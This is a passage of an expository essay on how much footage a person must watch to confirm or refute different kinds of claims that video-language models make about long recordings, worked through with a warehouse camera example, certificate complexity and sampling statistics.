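# What it costs to check claims about long video: existence, absence, order, count and duration

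## Five kinds of claim about a long recording

A video-language model is an AI system that takes a recording and a question in ordinary language and answers in words. Early models worked mainly on short clips, but current ones accept films, lectures, sports broadcasts and security footage that run for hours. Their answers contain claims, which are statements about the recording that are true or false. People often have to check these claims. A company may need to know whether it can act on an answer, and a developer may need to know whether the model should be rewarded for it in training. How long a person needs to check a claim depends on the kind of claim. A viewer can confirm within seconds that a collision happened at a given moment, but has to go through all the footage to confirm that no collision ever happened.

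One example is a ten-hour (600-minute) recording from a fixed camera over a warehouse loading bay. It shows a dock for lorries, a door, some racks and a storage cage. The manager asks a model what happened, and the answer contains five claims, each of a different kind.

| Kind of claim | Claim about the loading bay | The claim is true when |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A forklift hits a rack at 03:12:40. | the event happens at least once (here, at the stated time) |
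| Absence | Nobody enters the storage cage. | the event never happens in the recording, or in a stated part of it |
| Order | The door is locked before the alarm is set. | one event happens earlier than the other |
| Count | Exactly fourteen lorries are unloaded. | the number of occurrences equals the stated number |
| Duration | The door stands open for two hours in total. | the lengths of all the open intervals add up to the stated time |

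The timestamp 03:12:40 gives hours, minutes and seconds from the start of the recording.

Let N be the number of times an event happens. An existence claim without a timestamp means N ≥ 1 and an absence claim means N = 0, so each is the denial of the other. "At least fourteen" means N ≥ 14, and fourteen clips, each of a different unloading, are enough to prove it. "Exactly fourteen" means N = 14, which includes the absence claim that there was no fifteenth. The duration claim includes an absence claim too. If the door opens at times a₁, a₂, … and closes at b₁, b₂, …, the claim is that (b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂) + … = 120 minutes, which is true only if the door stays shut for the other 480. An order claim depends only on which of two events came first, however far apart they were.

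### What counts as one occurrence

These definitions don't specify how to count. Suppose a lorry pulls out half unloaded to let another vehicle through, then backs in again ten minutes later. Two equally careful viewers could disagree, one counting fourteen unloadings and the other thirteen lorries. They need a rule to settle the count, such as starting a new visit whenever the lorry returns to the dock, or only when it returns with a new load.

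Absence claims also need a rule. If a driver leans across the threshold of the cage to put down a parcel, the truth of "nobody enters" depends on what "enters" means. For the duration claim, the viewer has to decide whether a door ajar by a hand's width is open, and how close to two hours is close enough. If someone locks the door, unlocks it and locks it again, the order claim has to specify which locking it is about. Existence claims depend less on such rules, because one clear collision is enough and the viewer can ignore every doubtful scrape elsewhere in the ten hours. For a count or an absence, the viewer has to decide every doubtful case in the recording.

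Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *NexSight* when they built a set of 310 questions about long videos. They require each counting question to specify its units and its evidence to cover the whole scope of the count. They also set the allowed error in advance, from one to five seconds for timestamps. Human reviewers checked 370 candidate questions, rejected 60 and made small wording changes to another 122, about a third of the candidates, even though the pipeline that generated them was designed to produce questions with exact answers.

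### Sampled frames

Even a precisely worded answer may cover footage the model never received. A video file is a sequence of still images, called frames, and an ordinary camera records many each second. According to *Watch, Remember, Reason*, a survey of the field by Meng, Tan and colleagues (2026), models seldom process every frame because the frames of a long video often exceed the available memory, and only a small part of them usually bears on any one question. So the system selects some frames and drops the rest, a step known as frame sampling.

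The simplest method takes frames at regular intervals. By default, Google's Gemini models receive one frame per second, which would mean 36,000 frames for the loading bay. Many tests of models use far fewer. *Meta-Video* (2026), a paper on standardized evaluation, follows a common pattern of taking one frame per second up to a fixed maximum and spreading that maximum evenly across longer videos. On 100 long videos with 32 frames each, the even spread scored 49.33, against 47.33 for keeping one frame per second and cutting off the end of the video. The gain is small, but cutting may also remove the part that contains the answer.

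Spreading a fixed number of frames evenly over hours of video leaves long gaps between them. For videos that average 109 minutes, *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 64, 128 and 256 frames give one frame every 102, 51 and 26 seconds. On the ten-hour recording, 128 frames would be about four minutes and forty seconds apart. A person could walk into the storage cage, stay for two minutes and leave without appearing in any frame. *DATE* (2025), which proposes a different sampling method, also argues that when evenly spaced frames are seconds to minutes apart, sparse key moments are likely to fall between them. According to *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026), even strong models cannot reliably infer an anomaly from the surrounding frames when the frame that shows it is missing.

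Some systems therefore pick the frames that look most relevant to the question, but this can capture fewer brief events than even spacing does. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models on events that last only a moment, and compares 64 evenly spaced frames with 64 frames chosen by each of two relevance-based methods. The evenly spaced frames covered 582 of 609 events. One relevance-based method covered 567, and the other covered between 559 and 562. Such methods put more frames where they find a match, which leaves fewer for the rest of the video.

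In a newer approach, usually called agentic, the model itself chooses which parts of the timeline to load. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced this feature on 1 September 2026 and reported that it uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. The reduction comes largely from footage that the model does not load. Google's documentation recommends the agentic mode for long videos and for questions about specific moments, and the older fixed-rate mode for short clips or where a user needs frame-level precision across the entire clip. The claim "Nobody enters the storage cage" covers the entire ten-hour clip, so the advice on long videos favours the agentic mode while the advice on precision favours the fixed-rate mode. The documentation's sample response lists each load as a step with an identifier but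 no start or end time, so a person reading such a log could count the loads but could not tell which minutes they covered.

Xie and colleagues measured how much of the relevant footage a model finds when it directs its own search. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, 32 frames spread over each video and then let it choose six 30-second windows to examine more closely. On average, the frames it received fell within 41 per cent of the intervals that annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 20 per cent when the windows were evenly spaced. The budget was tight, and a larger one would presumably reach more of the evidence. In one case, the evidence lay at about 81 and 172 seconds, and the model's windows included neither moment. The model answered wrongly, but it answered correctly when given the right frames.

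The wording of an answer need not reveal how much of the footage the model received. A model can produce "nobody enters the storage cage" after receiving every second of the footage or just 128 still images.

### Certificates, counterexamples and watching cost

A person checking a claim looks for footage that settles it. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023), a dataset of questions about three-minute videos, introduced the term "temporal certificate" for the smallest set of clips that is enough to convince a human viewer that an answer is correct, without seeing the rest. The term comes from the theory of computation, where a certificate is evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer without solving the problem again. A certificate's length is the total length of its clips. For the forklift, it is a few seconds around 03:12:40.

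The length of a certificate depends on what the viewer may take for granted. Mangalam and colleagues give the example of a ten-second Kinetics-400 clip of a person skiing. The dataset sorts clips into 400 kinds of action. A viewer who knows that every clip has exactly one label needs only a fraction of a second, because seeing someone ski rules out the other 399. Without that knowledge, the viewer has to watch all ten seconds in case another action appears. Background knowledge can also shorten the certificate in the loading bay. If the dock has room for only one lorry, a second can't dock until the first leaves, so the viewer can skip ahead to that departure.

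He and colleagues instead measure the shortest unbroken stretch of video that contains all the necessary evidence. Their example is the question of how many times a man appears in a surveillance video. The viewer must also verify his absence at all other times, so adding up the clips in which the man is visible would understate the work. The two measures can differ widely on an order claim. Suppose someone locks the door at 09:20:00 and sets the alarm at 09:45:00, and each happens only once. The certificate that Mangalam and colleagues define consists of two clips of a few seconds each, while the unbroken stretch lasts twenty-five minutes. The clips better reflect the work of checking here, since a viewer who has both timestamps can skip everything in between.

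A counterexample is a clip that shows a claim to be false. One sighting of a person in the cage is a counterexample to the absence claim, and a fifteenth unloading is a counterexample to the count. Confirming a claim can take far more or far less viewing than refuting it. A two-second clip can refute "nobody enters the storage cage", but confirming it requires the whole recording. A short clip can also confirm "a forklift hits a rack at some point", which only the whole recording can refute. The loading-bay version of that claim gives a timestamp, so a look at 03:12:40 either confirms or refutes it. A viewer who watches half an hour of the ten hours and sees nobody near the cage has neither confirmed nor refuted the absence claim.

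The length of a certificate leaves out the time it takes to find the clips. Mangalam and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted to measure how much footage a viewer must understand to answer a question, apart from the work of searching. Xie and colleagues also note that one short window may be enough to verify an answer, although finding it can require a long exploration. A person checking an answer has to search as well, so watching cost is the total human time needed to find, view and judge the clips. If the model gives the timestamp 03:12:40, checking the forklift claim takes perhaps half a minute, with a replay or two to see whether the fork touched the rack or stopped short of it. Without the timestamp, the certificate is the same length, but the viewer may have to go through hours of footage to find it.

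Judging a claim is sometimes hard, at least for machines, even when sampling leaves out no frames. Three models that received every source frame for 43 questions in *Moment-Video* answered 9, 5 and 13 of them correctly.

### Raters, reward models and oversight

Raters, people whom developers hire to judge a model's answers, do much of the checking. Developers use some of these judgements only to measure how good a model is, and others for training. For training, a developer collects many answers with the raters' verdicts and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdict a rater would give. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read, and the developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In one widely used method, which Meng and colleagues outline, the model produces a group of answers to the same question, each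 answer receives a score, and training favours those that score above the others in the group. For some questions, a program can replace the reward model by comparing each answer with a known solution, but no such solution exists for a new recording that nobody has annotated.

The time needed to watch a recording affects the first step of this chain, the rater's verdict. A rater with twenty minutes to check an answer about the loading bay can look up the collision but cannot establish that the cage stayed empty, and usually has to give a verdict anyway. How these verdicts affect a model depends on which errors raters tend to let through.

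Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI answers that people cannot fully check themselves. Often people lack the expertise, as with a long proof in a specialist branch of mathematics, but the loading bay recording is hard to check because of the time it takes. Almost anyone can tell whether a person on the screen is stepping into a cage, but confirming the single claim that nobody did so takes ten hours at normal speed.

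## What has to be watched to confirm or refute each claim

Confirming that "nobody enters the storage cage" logically requires watching all ten hours of footage. A viewer can play it faster but cannot safely skip any of it. We can divide the recording into n segments of equal length and mark each one 1 if the event is visible in it and 0 if it is not. With one-second segments, the loading bay recording becomes a string of 36,000 ones and zeros, and the viewer learns each value only by watching its segment. Every claim is a statement about this string. We measure the work needed to confirm a claim by the number of segments the viewer must watch before the claim has to be true, whatever the remaining segments contain.

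This model assumes that the viewer reads every segment correctly, which real people do not, and that a single segment is long enough to recognise the event. It also assumes that the viewer knows nothing in advance about which strings are possible. Dropping this last assumption can greatly reduce how much of the video has to be watched, as explained later in this section.

### Existence and absence

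Suppose each segment of a video is marked 1 if it shows a forklift hitting a rack and 0 if it doesn't. The claim that a forklift hits a rack at some point is true if at least one segment is marked 1, and the claim that this never happens is true if every segment is marked 0. This is the OR function from computer science, which gives 1 if any bit in a string is 1 and 0 otherwise. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) defines a certificate as a set of positions, with their values, that fixes a function's result whatever the other positions hold. A single 1 fixes the result of OR at 1, so a certificate of size one is enough to confirm the existence claim or refute the absence claim. Fixing the result at 0 takes all n positions, so every segment has to be watched to refute the existence claim or confirm the absence claim.

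Suppose a viewer has watched 35,999 of the 36,000 segments and seen nobody in the cage. The remaining segment could be empty, which would make the absence claim true, or it could show a person stepping over the threshold, which would make it false. The same holds whichever segment the viewer leaves out, so confirming the claim requires watching all 36,000.

A viewer who chooses each segment in light of the earlier ones may still have to watch all n. *Decision Trees* (Arora and Barak, 2006) shows this with what computer scientists call an adversary argument, in which an opponent decides what each segment contains only when the viewer asks for it. The opponent answers 0 to the first n − 1 requests, whatever their order, and can still fill the last segment either way without contradicting an earlier answer. The viewer has to ask for that segment too, because the opponent can make either verdict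 wrong by putting a person in it if the viewer declares the cage empty, or leaving it empty if the viewer declares that someone entered.

The conclusion also applies to real recordings, which don't change while someone watches them, because the opponent's answers, with the last segment filled in, describe an ordinary fixed recording. Any viewing plan that stops early after seeing only zeros therefore gives a wrong verdict on at least one possible recording. Watching part of the footage may still support a statement about probability, which is weaker than a certificate.

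The adversary argument also applies to an existence claim without a timestamp. If the forklift hits the rack only in the segment the viewer reaches last, the viewer has to go through all 36,000 segments to find it. A correct timestamp removes almost all of this work, but an absence claim has no moment to timestamp. Arora and Barak roughly compare existence claims to NP, the class of computing problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, and absence claims to coNP, in which every "no" answer has one.

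Refuting a claim means confirming its denial, so the amount of video that has to be watched is reversed. One segment is enough to refute an absence claim, but refuting an existence claim requires watching all n segments.

Arora and Barak also note that every certificate for the result 1 must share a position with every certificate for the result 0 and differ from it there. Otherwise one recording could contain both, and the claim would be true and false at once. So a set of clips confirms a claim only if it overlaps every set of clips that could refute it. Any single second of the ten hours could refute the claim about the cage, so the confirming clips have to include every second. The same test shows how much footage has to be watched to check claims about count, order and duration.

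The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on the same asymmetry in the 1930s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with two claims. Nobody can definitively refute "unicorns exist", because failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but nobody can conclusively verify that claim.

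Popper's examples range over an unlimited world, but a recording is finite, and *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) explains another of his distinctions that covers this case. A strictly universal statement applies to an unlimited number of cases, while a numerically universal one applies to a finite set and is strictly a singular statement, because a long enough list of statements about particular cases could replace it. "Nobody enters the storage cage", said of ten recorded hours, is numerically universal because 36,000 statements about single seconds could replace it. A viewer can therefore verify it by watching every second. Popper's asymmetry was between what people can and cannot establish, but in a finite recording it becomes a difference in how much they have to watch.

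### Counts

For a count, a segment is marked 1 if an unloading begins in it, and the segments are short enough that at most one unloading begins in each. "Exactly fourteen lorries are unloaded" then means that the string contains fourteen ones. Fourteen sightings confirm those ones, but the viewer must also confirm the absence claim that no unloading begins in any of the other 35,986 segments. An unloading that began in a skipped segment would change the total, so confirming the exact count requires watching the whole recording.

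The fourteen clips must also show fourteen different unloadings. Xie and colleagues likewise say that evidence for exactly three occurrences has to rule out both an overlooked occurrence and a double count. Missed occurrences are outside the clips, and the evidence about double counting is often in the footage between them. Suppose one clip shows a white lorry at the dock at 02:10:00 and another shows a white lorry there at 02:45:00. These may be two deliveries or a single slow one. If each clip shows the start of an unloading, the viewer can tell them apart, because each unloading starts only once. If the clips show the middle instead, the viewer has to check each of the thirteen pairs of neighbouring sightings for a departure in between or a difference between the lorries. Different number plates show that the lorries are different, but identical plates don't show that there was only one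 delivery, since the same lorry may have come back with a second load.

Refuting the count takes much less viewing if it is too low than if it is too high. If fifteen lorries were unloaded, fifteen clips of different unloadings refute "exactly fourteen", and a viewer who has already accepted fourteen sightings needs only one more. If only thirteen were unloaded, the viewer has to show that there was no fourteenth anywhere in the video, which means watching at least 35,987 segments that contain no new unloading.

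A list of timestamps is of limited help in checking a count, because one wrong timestamp doesn't refute the total. Suppose the model lists timestamps for fourteen unloadings and the ninth shows an empty dock. The list is wrong, but the count may still be right, because the model may have missed a different unloading. A rater who has found only the bad timestamp doesn't yet know whether the count is false.

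### Order

"The door is locked before the alarm is set" has at least three readings when either event can happen more than once. The weakest is that someone locks the door before at least one setting of the alarm. Two clips are enough to confirm this, such as a locking at 09:20:00 and a setting at 09:45:00. To refute it, the viewer has to show that no locking comes before any setting. One way is to find the first locking, then check that nobody locked the door earlier and nobody set the alarm later. This requires watching essentially the whole recording, but looking for only one of the two events in each part.

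On another reading, the first locking comes before the first setting of the alarm. The two clips are then not enough, because someone may have already set the alarm at 06:00:00. The viewer also has to watch the 560 minutes before the locking to check for an earlier setting. The viewer doesn't have to show that the locking at 09:20:00 was the first, since an earlier one would also support the claim. To refute the claim on this reading, the viewer needs a clip of the alarm being set and has to watch all the footage before it to check that nobody locked the door. Xie and colleagues likewise group first and last occurrences with counts, as claims that need a broader search of the timeline to check.

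The strongest reading is that every locking comes before every setting. A clip of the alarm being set and a later clip of someone locking the door are enough to refute it, but confirming it requires watching the whole recording. Confirming the sentence therefore requires watching a few seconds, nine hours and twenty minutes, or ten hours of video, depending on what it means.

The manager may really want to know whether the door was still locked when someone set the alarm. If the camera shows the bolt at 09:45:00, the viewer only has to check that moment. If it does not, the viewer has to watch the twenty-five minutes after the door was locked to make sure that nobody unlocked it.

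### Duration

"The door stands open for two hours in total" means that the door is open throughout 7,200 of the 36,000 one-second segments. Any unwatched segment could change the total by a second, so confirming an exact duration requires watching the whole recording.

Suppose the model supports the claim with three intervals, from 01:00:00 to 01:40:00, from 04:10:00 to 05:00:00 and from 07:30:00 to 08:00:00. They last forty, fifty and thirty minutes, which adds up to two hours. The viewer can check in about a minute that the door opens or closes at each of the six boundaries. The viewer must still establish that the door stayed open throughout each interval and shut outside them. Someone may have closed it for ten minutes at 04:30:00. If someone also opened it for ten minutes at 06:00:00, the two errors cancel and the total is right although the list is wrong.

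Allowing a margin of error saves little viewing time. Suppose the claim is that the door is open for between 110 and 130 minutes of a 600-minute video. The door could be open for all or none of the time the viewer skips, so the total is uncertain by as many minutes as the viewer skips. The claimed range is only 20 minutes wide, so the viewer has to watch at least 580 minutes to confirm the claim.

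Refuting an exact duration also takes a lot of viewing. The viewer has to see more than two hours of open door if it was open for longer than two hours, or more than eight hours of closed door if it was open for less. No short clip can refute this claim on its own, whereas one can refute the claim about the cage.

### The costs for the loading bay

The table lists the least footage a viewer must watch to settle each claim, excluding any footage watched while searching for it. We assume the viewer has no background knowledge about the recording.

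| Claim about the loading bay | To confirm it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A forklift hits a rack at 03:12:40. | one clip at that time | the same clip |
| A forklift hits a rack at some point. | one clip | all 600 minutes |
| Nobody enters the storage cage. | all 600 minutes | one clip |
| At least fourteen lorries are unloaded. | fourteen clips | all but thirteen segments |
| Exactly fourteen lorries are unloaded. | all 600 minutes | fifteen clips if there were more; all but thirteen segments if there were fewer |
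| Some locking comes before some setting of the alarm. | two clips | essentially all 600 minutes |
| The first locking comes before the first setting of the alarm. | two clips and everything before the locking (560 minutes) | a clip of a setting and everything before it |
| The door stands open for exactly two hours. | all 600 minutes | just over two hours of open door, or just over eight hours of closed door |

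A viewer who watches all ten hours can check every claim in a single pass, provided they can watch the cage, the dock and the door at once, so the viewing times in the rows should not be added together. To refute the model's answer as a whole, the viewer needs only one false claim, preferably one that takes little viewing to refute.

Narrowing an absence claim proportionally reduces the footage needed to confirm it. "Nobody enters the storage cage between 03:00:00 and 03:10:00" takes ten minutes of footage to confirm. Claims about regular events can take fairly little footage to confirm or refute. "A guard passes the dock in every hour of the recording" takes ten clips to confirm, one from each hour, and one full hour without a guard to refute. Buhrman and de Wolf give a function of this form, an AND of several ORs, as an example. When the number of blocks equals the number of segments in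 each block, the certificate has about √n segments whether it confirms or refutes the claim. For the loading bay, √36,000 is about 190, so if the claim were that a guard passes at least once in every 190-second block, about 190 one-second clips would confirm it and one block without a guard would refute it.

### What a gap could hide

The string records only what is visible. If a parked lorry blocks the view of the cage for half an hour, even a viewer who watches every frame can't see what happens there during that time. The claim "nobody is visible entering the cage" may then be true while "nobody enters the cage" remains undecided.

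*RevisitQA* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a labelling rule. Its 2,577 questions cover short episodes, most under a minute long, in which the camera repeatedly leaves a place and comes back to it. Each question has three possible answers, plus a fourth option that the video so far does not settle the matter. A question is "Known" if the frames up to the moment of the question support exactly one answer and rule out the other two. A question about what is visible can be answered from the frames alone. A question about what actually happened becomes "Uncertain" when an unobserved gap could hide a relevant event. Of the 675 questions labelled "Uncertain", 508 have that label at least partly because an observation is missing.

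The more specific rules match the viewing requirements derived above. In one of the dataset's two simulated environments, a count is Known only if every counted action is fully in view. A question about something's present state requires a view of it after the last moment it could have changed. In one episode, a man in a white shirt stands by a wall at 14 seconds, and later views show people practising resuscitation but do not establish where he is. The question of where he is now is therefore labelled Uncertain, although his last known position is clear. Zhong and colleagues require a distinguishing mark, continuous tracking or the absence of look-alikes before treating objects in two views as the same object. An episode with several identical footballs fails this test because no view connects the ball at the side net with the one seen at the start.

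Under the rule for order, a single extra frame can change the label. In a simulated kitchen, a plate and a ladle disappear from their places, and the question is which comes back first. By 41 seconds the ladle is back, but the camera has not returned to the plate's place since, so the plate may have come back earlier. A frame at 43 seconds shows the plate's place still empty, and at 44 seconds the label is Known, with the ladle first. The frame settles the order because the dataset uses only objects that disappear and reappear once. If the plate could come back and vanish again, an empty place at 43 seconds would not rule out an earlier return.

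Views before and after a gap can also confirm that something happened inside it. In a kitchen episode, a bowl stands on a scale at 28 seconds and the scale is empty at 31 seconds, so someone removed the bowl, even though no frame shows this happening. But matching views don't confirm that nothing happened. If the bowl were on the scale in both views, someone could still have lifted it and put it back in between.

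Applying the rule requires judging what a gap "could" hide. Two people who independently labelled a sample of 141 items agreed on 84.4 per cent of them. Some of their disagreements may have been about blurred or ambiguous images, which also count as reasons for uncertainty.

Zhong and colleagues sampled one frame per second, which leaves a short gap after every frame. In their instructions for generating questions, they therefore restrict counts to visible units, such as distinct visible drawer openings, and forbid inferring how many actions took place between frames. The same restriction would make the claim about the cage much easier to check. Confirming "No person appears in the cage in any of these 128 frames" requires looking at 128 still images, but this claim is much weaker than the one the manager cares about.

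### Events with a minimum length

Sampled frames can miss an event only if it stays in view for less time than the gap between them. If an event always stays in view for at least m minutes, about T/m evenly spaced frames are therefore enough to establish that it never happened in a recording of T minutes. If every lorry that unloads stays at the dock for at least five minutes, about 120 frames are enough to check the ten hours.

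The following table assumes that a person looks at each still image for two seconds.

| Shortest possible event | Frames for ten hours | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 120 | 4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 300 | 10 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 3,600 | 2 hours |
| 1 second | 36,000 | 20 hours |

For events that last about a second, checking stills takes longer than playing the recording. The table also shows why a set of frames can be enough to check one claim but not another. The 128 evenly spaced frames from the earlier example could miss a two-minute visit to the cage, but they cannot miss a lorry that stays for five minutes.

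Counting visits from the frames also requires the dock to stay empty for at least five minutes between lorries, so that every visit and every empty spell appears in at least one frame. If one lorry leaves and another backs in two minutes later, neighbouring frames may both show a lorry at the dock, and the viewer may mistake two visits for one. The viewer would then need to read number plates or check the footage between frames.

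A duration can become much quicker to check in the same way. Suppose the door always stays open or shut for at least a minute. One frame per minute makes 600 frames, and each opening or closing falls between two neighbouring frames that show different states, with no other change between them. The viewer can find the change by looking at the midpoint, keeping the half in which the state changes, and repeating. Six looks narrow a minute to about a second. Three open intervals have six boundaries, so they need 36 more looks. About 636 stills can then replace ten hours of footage, with an error of about a second at each boundary.

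The saving is valid only if the minimum duration is correct. Five minutes may be a safe minimum for unloading a lorry, but a driver who arrives at the wrong warehouse may leave after one, so a claim about lorries that stop at the dock would need a shorter minimum than a claim about lorries that unload there. Relying on a minimum is especially risky for unusual events, because it usually comes from experience of ordinary ones. For example, taking a parcel from the cage may need far less time than storing one there.

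The event must also be recognisable for its whole minimum length. If another vehicle hides the lorry for three of its five minutes, frames five minutes apart can miss it. A still image may not show whether a forklift touched a rack or stopped just short of it. Zhong and colleagues count text and small objects as visible only if they are legible at the resolution the models receive. In one of their simulated environments, they also accept that an object has appeared or disappeared only when two consecutive frames show the change. Requiring two frames halves the permitted spacing, so checking for a lorry that stays five minutes would take about 240 frames.

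### Events that happen only once

If an event is known to happen exactly once, a clip of it also shows that it doesn't happen elsewhere in the recording. Suppose the alarm panel accepts only one setting per night. A clip of someone setting the alarm at 09:45:00 then confirms that nobody set it at any other time. That clip is enough to confirm "the alarm is set exactly once" without watching all ten hours. It also confirms "nobody sets the alarm before nine hours into the recording". If the door's lock has a similar restriction, all three readings of the order claim are equivalent, and two clips are enough to confirm or refute any of them.

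Knowing that an event happens *at most* once is much less useful, because it helps only after the viewer has found the event. Until then, the event could be in any unwatched segment, so confirming that it never happened still requires watching all 36,000.

The condition fails when people mistake a habit for a restriction. Staff might normally lock the door once, at the end of the shift, but one evening someone unlocks it to fetch a coat and locks it again. A viewer who relied on the habit would stop at the first locking and miss the unlocking and the second locking. The restriction has to come from something that makes repetition impossible, such as the design of the panel. A model's statement that it found only one locking does not establish the restriction, because it is itself an absence claim about the rest of the footage.

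### Running records in the picture

Some recordings show a running count of events. If a football scoreboard reads 0–0 at the final whistle, that single frame is strong evidence that neither side scored in ninety minutes of play. Suppose the loading bay had a display that counted completed unloadings. A frame showing 0 at the start and a frame showing 14 at the end would confirm "exactly fourteen" without any footage in between. The difference between two readings gives the count for the part of the recording between them, and a difference of zero indicates that no counted event occurred in that part.

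A record of this kind also makes occurrences easier to find. To find the seventh unloading, the viewer checks the display halfway through the recording. If the display shows 7 or more, the viewer keeps the first half, and otherwise the second. Repeating this step on the remaining part finds the right second among 36,000 in at most sixteen looks. The method works because the number on the display never goes down.

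If a counter on screen can go down, two equal readings don't show that nothing happened between them. A referee may disallow a goal after the scoreboard has changed, which returns the score to its earlier value. A counter may reset to zero at midnight or after a power cut. The viewer then has to find the reset or check often enough that the counter could not reset and climb back to the same value between two readings.

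A record can also fail to settle a claim because it measures something other than the claimed event. You can't tell from a basketball score of 60 how many baskets a team made, because baskets can be worth one, two or three points. A football score doesn't include missed shots. A counter on the cage door would show how often the door opened, but two people may go in together, or someone may open it only to look inside.

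The display also has to be right, because a claim checked only against it is no more reliable than the sensor or person that updates it. If a sensor misses one of 15 lorries, the display shows 14, and a viewer who looks only at the display cannot notice the error. The viewer could compare the display with the footage around a few unloadings, but would have to watch the whole recording to rule out every such error.

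## What watching only a sample can establish

A viewer who has watched one hour of the ten can't be certain that nobody entered the storage cage, but that hour still provides some evidence. If people had been in the cage for half of the recording, an hour of randomly chosen footage would almost certainly have shown one of them. Only exact claims require watching everything. A few minutes of viewing can be enough for an approximate answer about something common, but ruling out a brief event that happens only once still requires watching nearly the whole recording.

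As in the previous section, we divide the video into equal segments. Each is now one minute long, so the loading bay recording has 600. We assume that the viewer picks segments at random and notices the event in every watched segment that shows it.

### The chance of catching an event

Suppose the recording has N segments, the event shows in m of them, and the viewer watches n. The viewer could pick C(N, n) different sets of n segments, and C(N − m, n) of those sets contain no sign of the event. The detection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes at least one occurrence, is therefore

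d = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n).

For a single occurrence, this chance reduces to n/N. Watching 60 of the 600 minutes gives a 10 per cent chance of catching a single one-minute visit to the cage, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 570 minutes of watching. Repeated visits are much easier to catch.

| One-minute visits in the recording | Chance of catching at least one in 60 minutes | Chance in 300 minutes |
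|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of catching an event depends on how many segments show it, so one ten-minute visit that fills ten segments is as easy to catch as ten separate one-minute visits. Shorter segments can therefore help. Suppose the viewer spends the hour on 3,600 single seconds scattered at random instead of 60 whole minutes. A one-minute visit now covers 60 of the 36,000 segments, and the chance of catching it rises from 10 to 99.8 per cent. The chance of catching a one-second visit stays at 10 per cent. Scattered seconds also take longer to review than continuous footage, and a single second may show a man beside the cage without showing whether he went in.

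The formula assumes that the minutes watched are chosen at random. Someone who watches only the first hour has no chance of catching a visit in the ninth, and a thief who knows which minutes will be watched can steal during the others.

### What to conclude after seeing nobody

If a viewer watches n random segments and never sees an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of segments that show it is about 3/n. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. If that share is p, one random segment misses the event with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

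For a sample of 60 minutes, the bound is 5 per cent, or 30 of the 600 minutes. The exact formula, which accounts for the viewer never picking the same minute twice, gives 27. An hour of randomly chosen footage with nobody in the cage is therefore compatible with people being there for almost half an hour. The sample supports the claim that people are rarely in the cage, but it is far from enough to establish that nobody enters.

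The 95 per cent describes the method. If people had been in the cage for longer than the bound allows, fewer than one sample in twenty would have shown nobody. The manager probably wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the cage stayed empty, and that also depends on how likely it was before anyone watched. Let π be this prior probability of absence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of absence after a check without a sighting is

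π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − d)).

Suppose the cage stays empty in 800 of 1,000 recordings like this one, so π = 0.8, and in each of the other 200 someone enters once for a minute. An hour of random viewing per recording has a detection probability of d = 0.1, so it catches 20 of the 200 visits. Of the 980 recordings without a sighting, 800 are truly empty, so seeing nobody raises the probability that the cage stayed empty from 0.8 to about 0.82. Raising it to 0.99 takes a detection probability of 0.96, or 576 minutes of viewing.

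Seeing nobody in the same hour is stronger evidence of absence if people who enter the cage tend to do so often. With ten visits on each occasion, d is 0.65, and seeing nobody for an hour raises the probability that nobody entered to 0.92. A viewer who overlooks some of what is on screen has a lower d than the formula gives, and so learns less from seeing nobody.

### Durations and counts

Total duration is the easiest of the five kinds of claim to estimate from a sample. If the door is open for two of the ten hours, a randomly chosen instant has a 20 per cent chance of showing it open. The share of open-door instants in a sample of n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 400 instants is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way, so the viewer can report two hours, give or take about 24 minutes, after looking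 at 400 still images. At two seconds each, this takes about 13 minutes.

Halving the error takes four times as many instants. A checker could estimate the total to within ten minutes either way by looking at about 2,200 stills, which would take 75 minutes. To be certain of the same margin, the checker would have to watch at least 580 minutes of footage, so accepting a one-in-twenty risk of error saves more than eight hours. The precision depends on the number of instants and very little on the length of the recording, so the same 400 instants would be enough to estimate the share of time the door is open just as precisely in a hundred-hour recording.

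Counts are harder to establish from a sample. Suppose the dock handles fourteen lorries, and the viewer watches 60 random minutes, counts the unloadings that begin in them and multiplies by ten. On average, 1.4 unloadings begin in the sampled minutes. The viewer might see none, one, two or three, and would then report 0, 10, 20 or 30. The chance of seeing none is 22 per cent. The estimate is always a multiple of ten, so it can never be 14, and its standard error is about 11 lorries. Watching half the recording reduces the standard error to about 3.7, which is still too large for the viewer to tell fourteen lorries from twelve or sixteen.

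An exact count requires watching the whole recording, and a sample gives only an estimate. Statisticians often state the error of an estimate as the coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the estimated quantity. For K occurrences scattered over the footage, at most one to a segment, the share of footage needed for a coefficient of variation of c is roughly 1/(1 + Kc²). A coefficient of 0.3 requires watching 92 per cent of the footage for an event that happens once, 44 per cent for 14 lorries, and less than 1 per cent for 1,400 pallets, if the segments are short enough to separate the pallets.

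Still images show lorries at the dock but not how many came. A viewer who knows the average length of a visit can estimate the count. If a lorry is at the dock in 70 per cent of the images sampled from a ten-hour recording, the dock was occupied for about 420 minutes. If visits last 30 minutes on average, that makes about 14 visits. Any error in the average length carries over in full to the count.

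### Order

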